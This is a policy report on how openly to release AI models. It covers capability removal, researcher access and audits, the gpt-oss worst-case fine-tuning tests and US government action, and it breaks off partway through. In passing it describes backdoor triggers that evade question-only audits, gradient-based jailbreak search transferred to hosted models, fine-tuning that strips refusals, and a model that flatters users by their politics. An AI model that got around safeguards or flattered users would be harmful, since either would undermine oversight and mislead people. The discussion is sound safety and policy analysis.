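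Hacking ability is especially hard to leave out, because repairing a flaw in a program takes much of the same knowledge as exploiting it. Both also require skill at programming, which is one of the main things customers pay for. Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Claude Mythos 5 in simulated attacks even though Moonshot had reduced the hacking material in its training. Outsiders cannot tell how much the reduction achieved without an otherwise identical model trained without it, but Kimi K3.1 Pro is clearly still good at hacking.

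A developer that wants some users to have the dangerous ability can make two versions of the model. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), by Rathi and Radford, suggests that a developer could train a filtered model and then teach it the missing material fairly efficiently. Other researchers confine the dangerous knowledge to a small group of weights during training, so the developer can delete those weights before publication. Maiwald and colleagues note that the developer could then give the full model only to trusted users. In the Heron example, the security teams would get the full weights and the public would get the reduced ones, with no date set for releasing the full weights to the public.

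O'Brien and colleagues propose a simpler approach for hosted models: the provider could train one filtered model and connect it to a database of sensitive information only for trusted users. This would make use of the model's ability to work with information it never learned in training, which is a weakness in a published model.

Few developers say much about how they remove dangerous abilities or whether the removal lasts. Casper and colleagues examined the technical reports for ten of the most downloaded model families of 2025. Six mentioned choosing training data for safety, some in only a sentence or two, and none mentioned tamper-resistant training. Only OpenAI, for gpt-oss, reported testing what its model could do after deliberate harmful fine-tuning. Some developers may have done more than they reported. But a developer's statement that it filtered its data is of little use unless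 it also reports how much it removed and how much effort it would take to restore the ability. *The time window before biological AI spreads* recommends that evaluations of biological models before release account for what a model could do after someone trains it on more data. For example, a test of Evo 2's published weights alone would have found almost no skill with human viruses, though the model gains some with fine-tuning.

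## How much research can be done with partial access?

How much partial access limits research depends on the question. Researchers can often study how a model behaves with only a way to send it questions automatically. They usually need more access to study why it behaves that way, though not always a copy of the weights. The researchers who fine-tuned Evo 2 on viruses had the model's weights, and nobody could have run the same test just by sending the model requests.

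### What each kind of research needs

Bucknall and Trager (2023), in *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, divide what researchers do with a model into five groups: collecting its answers, fine-tuning it, inspecting its internal numbers, changing those numbers while it runs, and consulting information about how the developer made it. They checked which of these activities 66 papers on AI safety had relied on, and interviewed 12 researchers about how access affected their work.

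The sample included 25 papers on interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, and 19 on alignment, which here means making a model more honest and helpful and less abusive. None of these 44 papers relied on an API alone. Of the 44, 25 used a model built by the researchers' own organisation, and 17 used models that anyone could download. API access was more useful for evaluating what models can do, where 5 of 15 papers used only an API. Bucknall and Trager started from the publications of five AI organisations, so their figures probably overstate how much research happens inside companies.

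Published papers also don't show the projects that people gave up. Seven of the interviewees, all academics, said that access largely determined which projects they pursued. One described studying how a model keeps track of a symbol that stands for something else, like x in algebra. GPT-4 could do this easily, but the downloadable models of the time struggled, so there was little point in looking for the mechanism in them. This is less of an obstacle now that the best open-weight models are only months behind.

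The table combines these results with the techniques surveyed in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024).

| Kind of research | What it needs | Does ordinary hosted access supply it? |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioural testing | Many automated questions to a model that doesn't change during the study | Usually |
| Auditing | Questions and answers at least; for a thorough audit, internals, fine-tuning and development records | Partly |
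| Interpretability | The ability to read and change activations, and often weights | No |
| Fine-tuning studies | The ability to train the model, and details of the training method | Sometimes, if the provider sells fine-tuning |
| Reproduction | The same version, to repeat an experiment; training code and data, to repeat the training | Only for experiments, and only while the provider keeps the version running |
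| Work on private data | Weights on the researcher's own machines, or a secure environment that the data's owner accepts | Only if the data may leave the institution |

Providers could easily supply some of what researchers lack. Bucknall and Trager describe a researcher who attributed a model's behaviour to a particular kind of fine-tuning, then learned after publication that the model had never received it. One sentence from the developer would have prevented the mistake. Providers could also keep older models available. *Towards Publicly Accountable Frontier LLMs* (2023) points out that researchers benefit from studying these models, which providers often withdraw. Keeping them running uses hardware, but it doesn't give outsiders any more access to the weights.

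Few universities could afford to retrain a leading model, even if its developer published the code and data, but they could search the data for material that nobody could find by downloading the weights. Casper and colleagues cite researchers who found hateful and sexual material, including material related to child abuse, in widely used training datasets.

### Why audits need more than answers

An audit is a structured check of whether a model meets some requirement, such as not helping with weapons. Casper and colleagues argue that auditors who can only ask a model questions, known as black-box access, will miss important faults. A model accepts far more possible inputs than anyone can try, so an auditor can find faults but can't prove there are none. For example, if someone has trained a model to misbehave when it reads a particular phrase, an auditor who never types that phrase won't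 discover the problem.

Auditors with access to a model's internals can search more efficiently for prompts that produce harmful answers. They can calculate which change to a prompt would most raise the probability of a harmful answer, make the change, and repeat. Casper and colleagues note that some of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 came from running this search on open-weight models and then trying the resulting prompts on the hosted ones.

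They also give an example of how a model's internals could provide evidence that a fault is absent. An auditor wants to know whether a chatbot flatters users by adjusting its answers to their politics. The auditor can ask questions and collect consistent answers, but the next user might get a different one. With access to the activations, the auditor can train a small program to predict from them whether the user has claimed to be conservative or liberal. If the program fails, the model probably isn't using that information. This is better evidence than a long list of consistent answers, though a more powerful program might have succeeded.

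*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) is more favourable to questions and answers. It treats them as the minimum an audit requires, and notes that they work on a model of any design and show how the system would behave in practice. Both papers accept, though, that stronger access is sometimes necessary. Casper and colleagues also concede that, on language models, some attacks that use only questions compete well with those that use deeper access. Their paper mainly surveys techniques, and doesn't measure how many more faults auditors find with deeper access. In 2023, one of Bucknall and Trager's interviewees also thought interpretability was too immature for any of its methods to be trusted on questions of safety.

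At a minimum, auditors should be able to do whatever the model's users will be able to do. If a company plans to offer only a chatbot, auditors can fairly test what the public will get by questioning the finished product with its filters on. If it plans to publish the weights, auditors must be able to fine-tune the model and run it without the filters, because the public will do both.

### Research interfaces

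A provider can let researchers work on a model's internals without giving them a copy of the weights. *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024) describes a working system of this kind. NNsight is a free program for writing experiments, and NDIF, the National Deep Inference Fabric, is a service that runs them on large models.

In one example of how NNsight is used, a researcher gives Meta's Llama 3.1 8B the words "The truth is the" and wants to know what three particular numbers in one layer do. The researcher writes a few lines of code that set all three to 10. NNsight records these instructions as a graph, a map of which values to read or change at which point in the model's calculations, and sends it to the server. The server runs the model, makes the change at that layer, and sends back only the values the researcher asked to save. With the change, the model produces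 "lie" instead of "truth", which suggests that the three numbers help determine the meaning of its answer.

Each change applies to a single run, so many researchers can share one copy of the model without interfering with each other. They also don't have to load the weights, which takes longer for larger models. In tests, running experiments remotely saved time for models with 3 billion weights or more.

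NDIF makes research cheaper, but it offers only models whose weights are already public. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues say that companies could adopt the same design for their own models, and mention that Anthropic built an internal tool for similar work. The harder problem is deciding which numbers may leave the server. Casper and colleagues warn that some of them, such as weights multiplied by activations, might let an outsider reconstruct the weights. Blocking requests for those numbers also rules out some legitimate experiments, so they suggest a procedure for settling disputes over particular requests. The researchers Bucknall and Trager interviewed disagreed about how much an interface could hide. One thought it possible to map where a model does its processing without seeing the exact numbers, while another expected any such map to reveal a good deal about the architecture.

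### Secure rooms and secure chips

A company can also give auditors full access on its own premises. Casper and colleagues compare this with the International Atomic Energy Agency, which employs more than 300 inspectors from about 80 countries to visit nuclear facilities. On-site auditors can use any method they like, but they don't take the weights with them. This suits small numbers of professional auditors better than researchers who would have to travel far, such as doctoral students on other continents.

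However, a developer that hosts an audit on its premises may be able to watch it. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that most proposals for secure access protect the developer's secrets but not the evaluator's. A developer that sees the test questions may train its next model on them, even by accident, which would make that model's scores less informative.

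A secure enclave is meant to protect both sides. It is a computer whose chips encrypt whatever is in memory, so that even the owner of the data centre cannot read it. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, describe the procedure:

1. One party rents the enclave. This gives it the power to switch the machine off, but no other privilege.
2. The chip produces a signed record of the software it is running. Both parties compare this with the software they agreed on.
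3. The developer uploads the weights and the evaluator uploads the questions, each with the code needed to use them. Either may hide parts of its code if a program confirms that the hidden parts use only approved operations, none of which can send data out.
4. When both have approved the code, the enclave runs the test and releases the result to whoever they agreed should have it.

In 2024, OpenMined, a non-profit that writes privacy software, tried an earlier version with Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute, using GPT-2, which had long been public. The test itself took less than two hours, according to *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025). Trask and colleagues instead used a secret model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, and secret questions from a reserve set that no model had ever processed, covering subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks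 and self-harm.

The protection was incomplete. Part of Google's code was too difficult to rewrite for the evaluators to inspect, and the evaluators agreed to go ahead anyway. The method also depends on the chip maker and the cloud provider not conspiring against a user. In this case Google owned the model, rented out the computer and ran the service that verified the signed record, so the evaluators had to trust Google more than the design intends. Trask and colleagues, many of whom work at Google, acknowledge the problem with verification. They add that legal agreements and code review now take more effort than the computing does.

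The test also used only questions and answers, so although it kept the exam secret, it gave the evaluators no deeper view of the model. An enclave could in principle run fine-tuning or interpretability experiments too, but the largest models would need many connected chips, and this test used one.

### Gated downloads and the example of health databases

A gated download supports more research than any interface, because the recipient can do anything that the weights allow. It is also the easiest form of partial access to leak, as Meta found when LLaMA's weights leaked. Medical researchers have been sharing sensitive files with approved people for much longer than AI developers have.

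The US National Institutes of Health runs dbGaP, a database that links genetic information to health. A researcher applies with an institution, which takes responsibility for the data, and a committee of government staff checks that the proposed use matches what the participants consented to. UK Biobank holds health information on more than 500,000 volunteers. It removes names, addresses and similar details before supplying the data to researchers under an agreement with their institutions.

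In April 2026, someone offered UK Biobank data for sale on a Chinese shopping site. The data came from three research institutions with approved access, and UK Biobank (2026) called this a serious breach of its agreement with them. The British and Chinese governments helped get the listings removed before anyone bought the data, according to IntelliNews' *UK Biobank data breach sees participant research data listed*. UK Biobank suspended the three institutions and also closed its research platform to everyone else, as Times Higher Education's *UK Biobank access suspended after major health data breach* (2026) reported. In mid-November, nearly seven months later, Caixin's *闲鱼泄露健康数据事件溯源 英国生物银行将加强审查* (2026) reported that access would reopen in stages, with fuller checks on researchers' identity and qualifications and on how well institutions manage data.

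Gated access can therefore fail even when it is limited to recognised institutions, and one failure can interrupt the work of thousands of people who followed the rules. UK Biobank responded by limiting the size of files that researchers can take off the platform. It is also building what the trade publication Xtalks describes as an automated "airlock", meant to let researchers export results but not participants' data. The equivalent for AI models would be moving from gated downloads towards hosted access.

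A limit on file size might work even better for weights than for medical data, since a leading model's weights fill terabytes while a valuable table of diagnoses could be quite small. However, UK Biobank can make a leak less harmful by removing names, and weights have no direct equivalent. The closest option is to remove a dangerous ability, which researchers may want to study. A thief can also run and alter stolen weights, and use them against people who had nothing to do with the original research.

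Delays in approval also matter more for AI models than for health records. A health record stays useful for decades, but open-weight models have recently matched leading closed ones within months. If approval takes three months, much of the period when research on a model could influence its use may have passed. UK Biobank also has little to fear from what researchers find in its data, whereas an AI company that controls access to its model chooses who may look for faults in its own product.

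### When free weights are still out of reach

Even when researchers can download a model without applying for access, many lack the hardware to use it. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B needs at least eight H100 chips, and that is at reduced precision. At its original precision it needs 11, or 12 for the longest inputs, according to Solaiman and colleagues, who assume a price of $25,000 per chip. Twelve chips would cost about $300,000. Fine-tuning all the model's weights takes 3.25 terabytes of memory, the capacity of 41 chips, which would cost about $1 million. Renting chips is cheaper for a short project, and some fine-tuning methods adjust only a small fraction of the weights, usually with some loss of quality.

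Published code can be unusable if it is poorly documented or depends on software that only the developer has. Even when everything runs, a model that works badly in a researcher's language may be of little use. Hosted access removes most of the hardware problem but creates a smaller one, because providers charge for each token. A doctoral student told Bucknall and Trager that running enough questions to get statistically reliable results could become expensive.

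These obstacles have affected what researchers study. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues examined 184 interpretability papers. Of those published since February 2023, 60.6 per cent studied models that scored below 40 per cent on a standard multiple-choice test of general knowledge, although much better models were available to download. Some researchers choose small models because they are easier to understand, so hardware limits do not fully explain the use of weaker models. But findings about weak models may not apply to the strong ones that people worry about.

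The problem is worse in poorer countries. In a foreword to *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (Stinckwich, Wong and colleagues, 2026), Tshilidzi Marwala, who heads the United Nations University, writes that an openly licensed system can remain out of reach because the data, computing power and expertise are concentrated elsewhere. A shared service such as NDIF supplies computing power, and might help a university without its own chips more than another set of published weights would.

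### Who counts as a researcher?

People can study published weights without anyone's permission, which is one of the best arguments for publishing them. Research interfaces, secure environments and gated downloads all require someone to decide who qualifies for access.

Some exclusions are deliberate. Companies block users in certain countries, and in 2025 the National Institutes of Health closed dbGaP to institutions in China, Russia and four other countries. Selection criteria can also exclude people unintentionally. Meta's preference for applicants with earlier publications would have counted against the two students who copied GPT-2. Solaiman and colleagues warn that providers that select researchers by field may miss contributions nobody foresaw. Kembery and colleagues add that limits on fine-tuning may most harm speakers of languages the model handles badly, who have the most to gain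 from adapting it.

A provider can also refuse access to its critics. Unless a law or contract requires access, the provider can usually turn an applicant away by citing security or a shortage of staff, so a refusal meant to avoid criticism would be hard to prove. Casper and colleagues say that developers have strong incentives to limit auditors' access when no law requires it. They cite Google's claim, made while lobbying the European Union in 2021, that there would always be better ways to check an AI system than direct access to its source code. A company can also admit a critic on terms that prevent publication. Bucknall and Trager would give sensitive details only to trusted researchers who agree not to share them, and they concede that this could limit what those researchers publish.

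Several proposals would take at least part of the decision away from the company. Bucknall and Trager suggest a board, independent of the company's own research, that would weigh the costs and benefits of each project. A board that the company appoints and pays might still favour it. Bucknall and Trager also consider an outside organisation between developers and researchers, but warn that it must not make AI research much harder to enter or give the leading companies even more power. Mozilla's *External researcher access to closed foundation models* (2024) recommends that policymakers create an independently run access programme. GovAI's *Sharing Powerful AI Models* suggests that governments could require providers to let outsiders study any model in wide use.

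Financial auditing offers a precedent for protecting both secrets and independence. Casper and colleagues describe how American auditors sign confidentiality clauses, follow common professional standards and must by law avoid conflicts of interest. Similar rules would suit professional AI auditors, but they would be a heavy burden for an academic who wants to run one experiment. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, from the British defence and security institute RUSI, recommends time-limited access and includes a matrix relating types of access to their security risks. Under such a system, the requirements could be much lighter for someone who only wants to query a model than for someone who wants to inspect its weights.

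Researchers who already have hosted access need a different kind of protection. To test whether a model will help with a crime, they have to ask it to, and the provider may mistake them for criminals and close their accounts. Mozilla recommends that providers offer a safe harbour, a promise not to punish or sue people who test a model in good faith and report what they find responsibly. This makes testing less risky, but it doesn't oblige a company to give anyone deeper access, and a company can withdraw a voluntary promise. Mozilla also wants fast-track appeals for researchers. Someone who wins an appeal after six months may regain access to a model that its developer has already replaced.

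## How could a developer or regulator decide how openly to release a model?

Özcan and colleagues found no commonly adopted standard for deciding when to publish an advanced model's weights. However, the methods that researchers and companies have proposed since 2023 overlap, and together they suggest a procedure with six steps:

1. Name the threat: who might misuse the model, for what, and with what resources.
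2. Test the model as a determined misuser could modify it, as well as in its released form.
3. Compare the results with what the same person could already do using other models and tools.
4. Weigh the benefits of each level of access, including what people lose if the developer withholds the model.
5. Choose a level.
6. State in advance what evidence would justify more access or less.

A regulator could follow these steps for a whole class of models, or check that a developer had followed them for a particular model. People disagree most about what to compare a model with, and about who has to prove their case when the evidence is limited.

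### Naming the threat

"Hacking" is too vague a threat to test for. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) complain that researchers often group different dangers under cybersecurity, although finding software flaws and writing malware need separate analysis. An analyst should also specify the attacker, because a lone hacker and a government agency have different methods and resources.

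Tse and colleagues sort possible misusers into four groups. Ordinary users rely on ready-made tools and published jailbreaks. Skilled developers can fine-tune a model on a single server. Professional teams can retrain it thoroughly and build tools around it, and a few organisations have resources comparable to the original developer's. Amateurs can download a model that professionals have altered, so a developer worried only about amateurs still has to find out what professionals could do to its model.

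### Marginal risk

Kapoor and colleagues argue for judging open models by their marginal risk, the risk they add beyond what people can already do with other tools. If a model repeats biological facts that anyone can find on Wikipedia, its answers add little danger, however alarming they look. An analyst using their method first describes the threat, the level of risk without open models, and the existing defences. The analyst then presents evidence of the risk that open models add, considers how easily defenders could respond, and states the remaining assumptions and uncertainties.

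Kapoor and colleagues tried the method on two threats: automated discovery of software flaws and sexual images of real people. Programs that find software flaws automatically existed long before language models, and defenders use them too. In February 2024, the researchers knew of no evidence that criminals had successfully used open models to find flaws, so they rated the marginal risk as low. They reached the opposite conclusion about sexual images. Photo editors could already produce these, but open image generators let people without any skill make pictures of a particular person on a laptop or phone, and had already caused documented harm.

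Kapoor and colleagues' method has held up better than their answer on hacking, since by 2026 GLM-5.3 could turn Firefox's published fixes into working attacks. They had expected the risk to change as models and defences improved. They also applied their method to seven earlier studies of misuse and found six too incomplete to show that open models had increased the risk, though they did not conclude that the six were wrong.

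The result depends on what the analyst compares the model with. A capable model may help an attacker much more than a web search would, but hardly more than a similar model that people can already download. A developer choosing between publishing weights and offering hosted access should compare the two directly. Kapoor and colleagues warn against assuming that the hosted version is safe, because users get around its safeguards too. A substitute matters only if attackers can get it in time to use it.

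### Small increases can add up

A developer can use marginal risk to justify almost any release if someone else has just published a similar model. Suppose each new model makes attackers 5 per cent more effective than they would be with the best model they could already download. No single release looks important, but 15 in a row would double the attackers' effectiveness. Tse and colleagues warn about this, as do Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, a paper by OpenAI staff. Wallace and colleagues recommend that developers also consider absolute risk, which is how dangerous a model is regardless of what else is available.

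One remedy is to compare each new model with what people could download on a fixed date, such as two years earlier, as well as with the best current alternative. This would reveal a gradual rise in risk, though it might exaggerate it if defences had also improved since then. An absolute limit is most useful to a regulator, who can apply it to everyone. Such limits are becoming more relevant, because Casper and colleagues point out that developers of closed models have reported approaching critical risk thresholds, which suggests that open-weight models could soon cross them.

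### How OpenAI tested gpt-oss

OpenAI's testing of gpt-oss is probably the best-documented pre-release assessment of an open-weight model. Petropoulos and colleagues report that OpenAI postponed the release in July 2025 for more safety testing. OpenAI published the weights on 5 August. The larger of the two versions has about 117 billion weights and fits on a single data-centre chip, which means far more people can run it than can run Kimi K3.1 Pro.

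Wallace and colleagues first described an attacker, a person or group with technical expertise who can collect specialist data and spend millions of dollars on computing, but could not train a comparable model from scratch. OpenAI's original training run took 2.1 million chip-hours, which would cost about $8.4 million at $4 per chip-hour. An attacker at the top of the assumed budget could therefore afford to repeat the run once, and would mainly lack the expertise to do so.

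The researchers then did what such an attacker might do, using OpenAI's own training methods. They rewarded the model for complying with dangerous requests until it refused almost none, and it kept its general abilities. For biology, they trained it to search the web and gave it specialist material, including laboratory procedures with errors that another model had inserted for it to find. For hacking, they trained it on 264 "capture the flag" challenges, in which the solver breaks into a system to find hidden text.

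The biology results below come from Wallace and colleagues and from OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). A "strong expert" is one who scored better than about 80 per cent of the experts tested.

| Test | Experts' score | gpt-oss after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Written questions on the stages of making a biological weapon | About 20% | Above the experts |
| Multiple-choice questions on practical knowledge that is hard to look up | 63% for a strong expert; 80% for the experts' most common answers | Between the two |
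| Finding errors in published laboratory procedures | 42% for the median expert; 54% for the higher standard OpenAI used | Below both |
| Finding errors in unpublished procedures | 36.4% for a strong expert | Below |

Whether the model matched the experts on the multiple-choice test depends on which expert score is used. OpenAI also compared gpt-oss with o3, a hosted model it had rated below "High", the level at which a model would give novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. Fine-tuned gpt-oss did worse than o3 on most of the tests. Wallace and colleagues report that it scored one point higher than o3 on the multiple-choice questions, but *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) gives OpenAI's result as 1.2 points below OpenAI's leading closed model. OpenAI tested slightly different versions of gpt-oss for its paper and its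 model card, which may explain the discrepancy.

Fine-tuning helped much less with hacking. The altered model scored three points below o3 on professional-level puzzles, and no model could complete any of five simulated network attacks unaided. The altered model mostly failed for general reasons, such as managing its time badly or abandoning a promising approach. Wallace and colleagues estimated that it would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve three-quarters of the professional set. An attacker might make that many attempts on a private copy of some software, but would risk detection on a live system.

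OpenAI also compared gpt-oss with other open-weight models. At first it mainly used DeepSeek's R1, and the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio found that fine-tuned gpt-oss generally did better. Two more Chinese models, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking, came out during the assessment. Their scores were close enough to its own model's for OpenAI to conclude that gpt-oss would not significantly advance what open models could do in biology. Petropoulos and colleagues reasonably object that this standard is "a moving target", since gpt-oss looked safer once rivals had released their models. But OpenAI did not fine-tune the rival models, so it probably underestimated their capabilities and overstated how much gpt-oss would add.

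The tests could also have underestimated gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues had fairly little specialist training data, gave the model simple tools, and did not try adding back the dangerous documents that OpenAI had filtered out of its original training data. They judged the added risk to be small but described their results as noisy.

### Who could have stopped the release?

OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that gpt-oss did not reach the High level in biology or hacking, even after fine-tuning. Three outside reviewers had commented on the methods: SecureBio, the researcher Daniel Kang, and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. OpenAI acted on 11 of their 22 recommendations.

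METR (2025) describes its limited role in the review. It worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve its account before publication. OpenAI accepted only recommendations it could carry out within 14 working days, and did not ask METR whether releasing the weights was a good idea. The review still improved the tests. For example, OpenAI replaced an earlier version of the test on published laboratory procedures, which had overestimated the models' performance, and added training data aimed at that skill.

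METR's main remaining concern was what OpenAI counted as High. The hosted model o3 had already beaten OpenAI's expert baselines on three of four biology tests, so the fourth, on published procedures, seemed especially important to the classification. OpenAI told METR that it had set internal thresholds in advance, but did not share them or the reasoning behind them. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how far below High gpt-oss was.

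Shortly before the release, Özcan and colleagues criticised OpenAI's assessment because it was voluntary, followed the company's own framework and had no outside oversight. The outside reviews only partly address this criticism, because the reviewers could advise OpenAI but had no authority to delay the release. An independent body might well have approved gpt-oss anyway, since comparable models were already available. The lack of authority would matter more for a model that was clearly more dangerous than anything people could already download. OpenAI also did more than some rivals. Petropoulos and colleagues note that DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar ability within weeks without presenting comparable evaluations.

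### GLM-5.3, a year later

The closest recent counterpart is Z.AI's assessment of GLM-5.3 in 2026. According to Tse and colleagues, some of whom work at Z.AI, the company completed its safety evaluations before publishing the weights, which was the last stage of the release.

This release was more gradual than OpenAI's, but Tse and colleagues' account is much less informative. They give no test results and do not say whether anyone fine-tuned the model for misuse or what finding would have stopped the release. Anthropic staff later got past the published model's safeguards with simple techniques. Z.AI may have known this was possible and judged the remaining risk acceptable, but readers of the account cannot check. A staged release gives a developer time to find problems, but outsiders need the results to judge whether the developer used that time well.

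### Weighing the benefits

Kapoor and colleagues say that their method is not enough on its own to make release decisions, because it does not weigh risks against benefits or consider the downsides of withholding a model. A developer could assess benefits the same way as risks, by asking what each level of access adds. A hospital that must keep its records on its own machines gets little from hosted access but a lot from weights. A student who wants help with an essay can use either, so that benefit is not a reason to publish weights. If a similar model is already downloadable, another one may add little benefit as well as little risk, unless, for example, it has a better licence or handles a neglected language well.

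AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025), a guest commentary, argues that cautious policies neglect the downsides of withholding models. If developers publish only models well behind their best, businesses and public agencies will have to rent the most capable ones from a few companies and will be unable to inspect or adapt them. The commentary cites 140,000 published derivatives of Meta's Llama models and 160,000 of Alibaba's Qwen. These counts show that many people want to adapt open models, but they don't measure how useful the results are.

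AI Frontiers would permit powerful open models by default and restrict them only when there is strong evidence of an unacceptable risk that cheaper measures can't reduce. Özcan and colleagues would require credible evidence that a developer can manage the risks before it releases a model. The two sides could agree about every test result and still disagree about the release, because they place the burden of proof differently.

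The better rule probably depends on the kind of harm. Fraud is common enough for investigators to learn from experience, and no single case is catastrophic, so it makes sense to ask for evidence of harm before restricting a model. Waiting for that evidence is much harder to defend when the first clear case could be an epidemic. Even then, a developer should have to describe a plausible route from the model to the harm, or it could justify withholding anything. The two sides are closer on procedure. AI Frontiers would accept, if necessary, a requirement for developers to get independent evaluations before release, share the findings with government institutes and document their decision.

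### Choosing a level

*How Does Access Impact Risk?* (Brammer, 2023) rated six kinds of risk at seven levels of access. The report came from the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, and drew on a working group of AI developers and researchers. In the table, "race to the bottom" means developers cutting corners on safety to keep up with each other, and "rule-breaking" means failing to follow legal and technical safeguards or a model's terms of use.

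| Access | Race to the bottom | Malicious use | Unforeseen abilities | Rule-breaking | Loss of human control | Reinforcing bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Low | Low | Low | Low | Low | Medium-high |
| Published paper | Medium | Low | Low-medium | Low | Low | Low |
| Hosted, answers only | Low | Low-medium | Low | Low | Low | High |
| Hosted, with more insight into the model | Medium | Medium | Low | Low | Low | Medium-high |
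| Gated download | Medium-high | Medium-high | Medium-high | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Open download | High | Medium-high | Medium-high | Medium-high | Medium-high | Medium |
| Fully open | High | High | High | High | High | Medium |

Most risks rise with access, but Brammer rated the risk of bias highest for ordinary hosted models, because they reach many users who can't look inside them. Wider access helps researchers find biases, although people may keep using old copies after the developer has corrected the model. Brammer gave gated and open downloads the same rating for malicious use, partly because a gated model may leak, as LLaMA did, but rated them differently for rule-breaking and human control.

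The matrix's ratings don't account for how capable a model is. Brammer gives Mistral 7B, a small model from 2023, as an example of full openness, so its risk of malicious use would be "high". A hosted model that could break into company networks would get "low-medium". So the matrix is useful for comparing ways of releasing the same model, but not for comparing models. Some ratings also come from the working group's judgement, including those for loss of human control, where Brammer knew of no study that had identified an actual case. Because the matrix leaves out benefits, someone who relied on it alone would rarely choose to publish weights.

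In July 2025, the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, published a tiered proposal by Özcan and colleagues that bases access on how well a developer has demonstrated safety. Most models could remain freely downloadable. If a model exceeded a safety threshold but had clear scientific value, researchers with checked credentials could download it, and others could experiment with it in a sandbox, an isolated environment, without getting the weights. A model that nobody could release safely would stay closed. Özcan and colleagues accept that this might eventually leave most of the world without access to some models.

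The proposal does not specify how many tiers there should be, which test scores would separate them, or how much evidence a developer would need. It would have government AI safety institutes set the thresholds with specialists in fields such as chemical weapons. That is sensible, since the specialists know more about the threats, but it leaves the hardest part of the decision unsettled, so two regulators could adopt the proposal and reach opposite conclusions about the same model.

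Tse and colleagues offer a more explicit scheme with three zones. In the green zone, where the risk is broadly acceptable even with the safeguards removed, a developer may publish a model's weights. In the yellow zone, it should use a staged release, hosted access or release only to approved recipients. In the red zone, it should suspend the release. Tse and colleagues recommend an overall judgement of the model's abilities, its likely misusers, its conditions of use and society's capacity to cope with harm, so the same model could move from yellow to green as defences improve. They do not give numerical boundaries for open-weight models either.

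They also argue that an open-weight model should count as dangerous at a lower level of ability than a hosted one, because people can modify it and nobody can monitor its use. OpenAI instead addressed part of this problem by keeping its threshold and testing a modified version of gpt-oss. A developer that both lowered its threshold and tested a modified version could count the danger of fine-tuning twice. Some extra margin would still be reasonable, because attackers may think of modifications the testers did not.

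### Deciding what would change the decision

A developer that sets its threshold after seeing its test results can always choose one that its model passes. Ideally, METR would like developers to publish their thresholds and keep them the same across models. Since new tests sometimes make changes necessary, METR suggests, as a compromise, that developers tell the public or outside reviewers about any change before running the tests.

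Suppose the developer of Heron, the invented model whose weights are due for publication on 1 December, announces these conditions in September:

- **Publish on schedule** if Heron, after fine-tuning for hacking, does no better in simulated attacks than the best downloadable model, or if users have installed patches for at least 90 per cent of the serious flaws that the security teams found.
- **Postpone for three months** if Heron does better and users have installed fewer patches than that.
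- **Keep the weights private**, whatever the other results, if untrained volunteers can complete an attack with the fine-tuned model that they can't complete with any downloadable one.

The numbers are arbitrary, but anyone could check in December whether the developer had kept to them. Other events could also change the decision, such as a leak from one of the university labs, which would leave much less reason to withhold the weights. Tse and colleagues recommend new tests whenever a developer materially changes a model's training, its tools or the way it is released. Because publishing the weights is permanent, any finding that might justify keeping them private has to come before release.

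The developer could present its reasoning as a safety case, a method that Özcan and colleagues recommend and credit to the UK's AI Security Institute. A safety case makes a precise claim about safety and sets out the argument linking it to the evidence. Heron's developer might claim that publishing the weights would not help an untrained person break into a company's network. To support that claim, it would need results from the fine-tuned model and from the volunteers, a comparison with other downloadable models, and a reason to think that the simulated attacks resemble real ones. A regulator could accept the test results but reject the claim. For instance, the simulated network might have been so much easier to attack than a real company's that every model got through, so the test could not show what Heron added.

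## What have governments done about model release so far?

Most government action on model release has been voluntary or improvised. The United States has invited developers to show it their strongest models before release, and once ordered a company to restrict two of them. The European Union has a binding law with lighter duties for open-source models, and China has proposed export controls that exempt technology already published. Some of these measures support graded release, while others restrict release or encourage developers to publish everything.

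### NTIA's advice in 2024

In 2023 President Biden asked for advice on powerful models whose weights anyone could download, and the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) responded in July 2024. NTIA's *Policy Approaches and Recommendations* considered three options: restricting the publication of weights, monitoring the field and preparing to respond, or accepting or promoting openness. NTIA recommended the second. It advised against restrictions "at this time" but wanted the government to keep the option of restricting some classes of weights later.

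NTIA's plan was to collect evidence, evaluate it, and act on the results. To get the evidence, it wanted the government to encourage and standardise audits of AI models and, if appropriate, require them. It also thought the abilities of closed models were a good guide to what open ones might do. That has held up well, since open-weight models have matched leading closed ones on hacking tests within months.

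Monitoring works less well when a release is permanent, because a government that discovers a danger after publication is too late to prevent it. Testing the best closed models partly solves this problem. If open-weight models lag behind them by four to seven months, officials have about that long to prepare. But NTIA's plan depended on the government being ready to act within that time. In practice, the plan supported open publication for the time being, without promising to support it permanently.

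### The executive order of 2 June 2026

By spring 2026, the US government wanted to see powerful models before their public release. In May, the Commerce Department announced agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). President Trump pulled one version of an executive order amid concerns that it would make American companies less competitive, according to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*. He signed a revised version on 2 June.

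The order's text, Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), describes a voluntary process:

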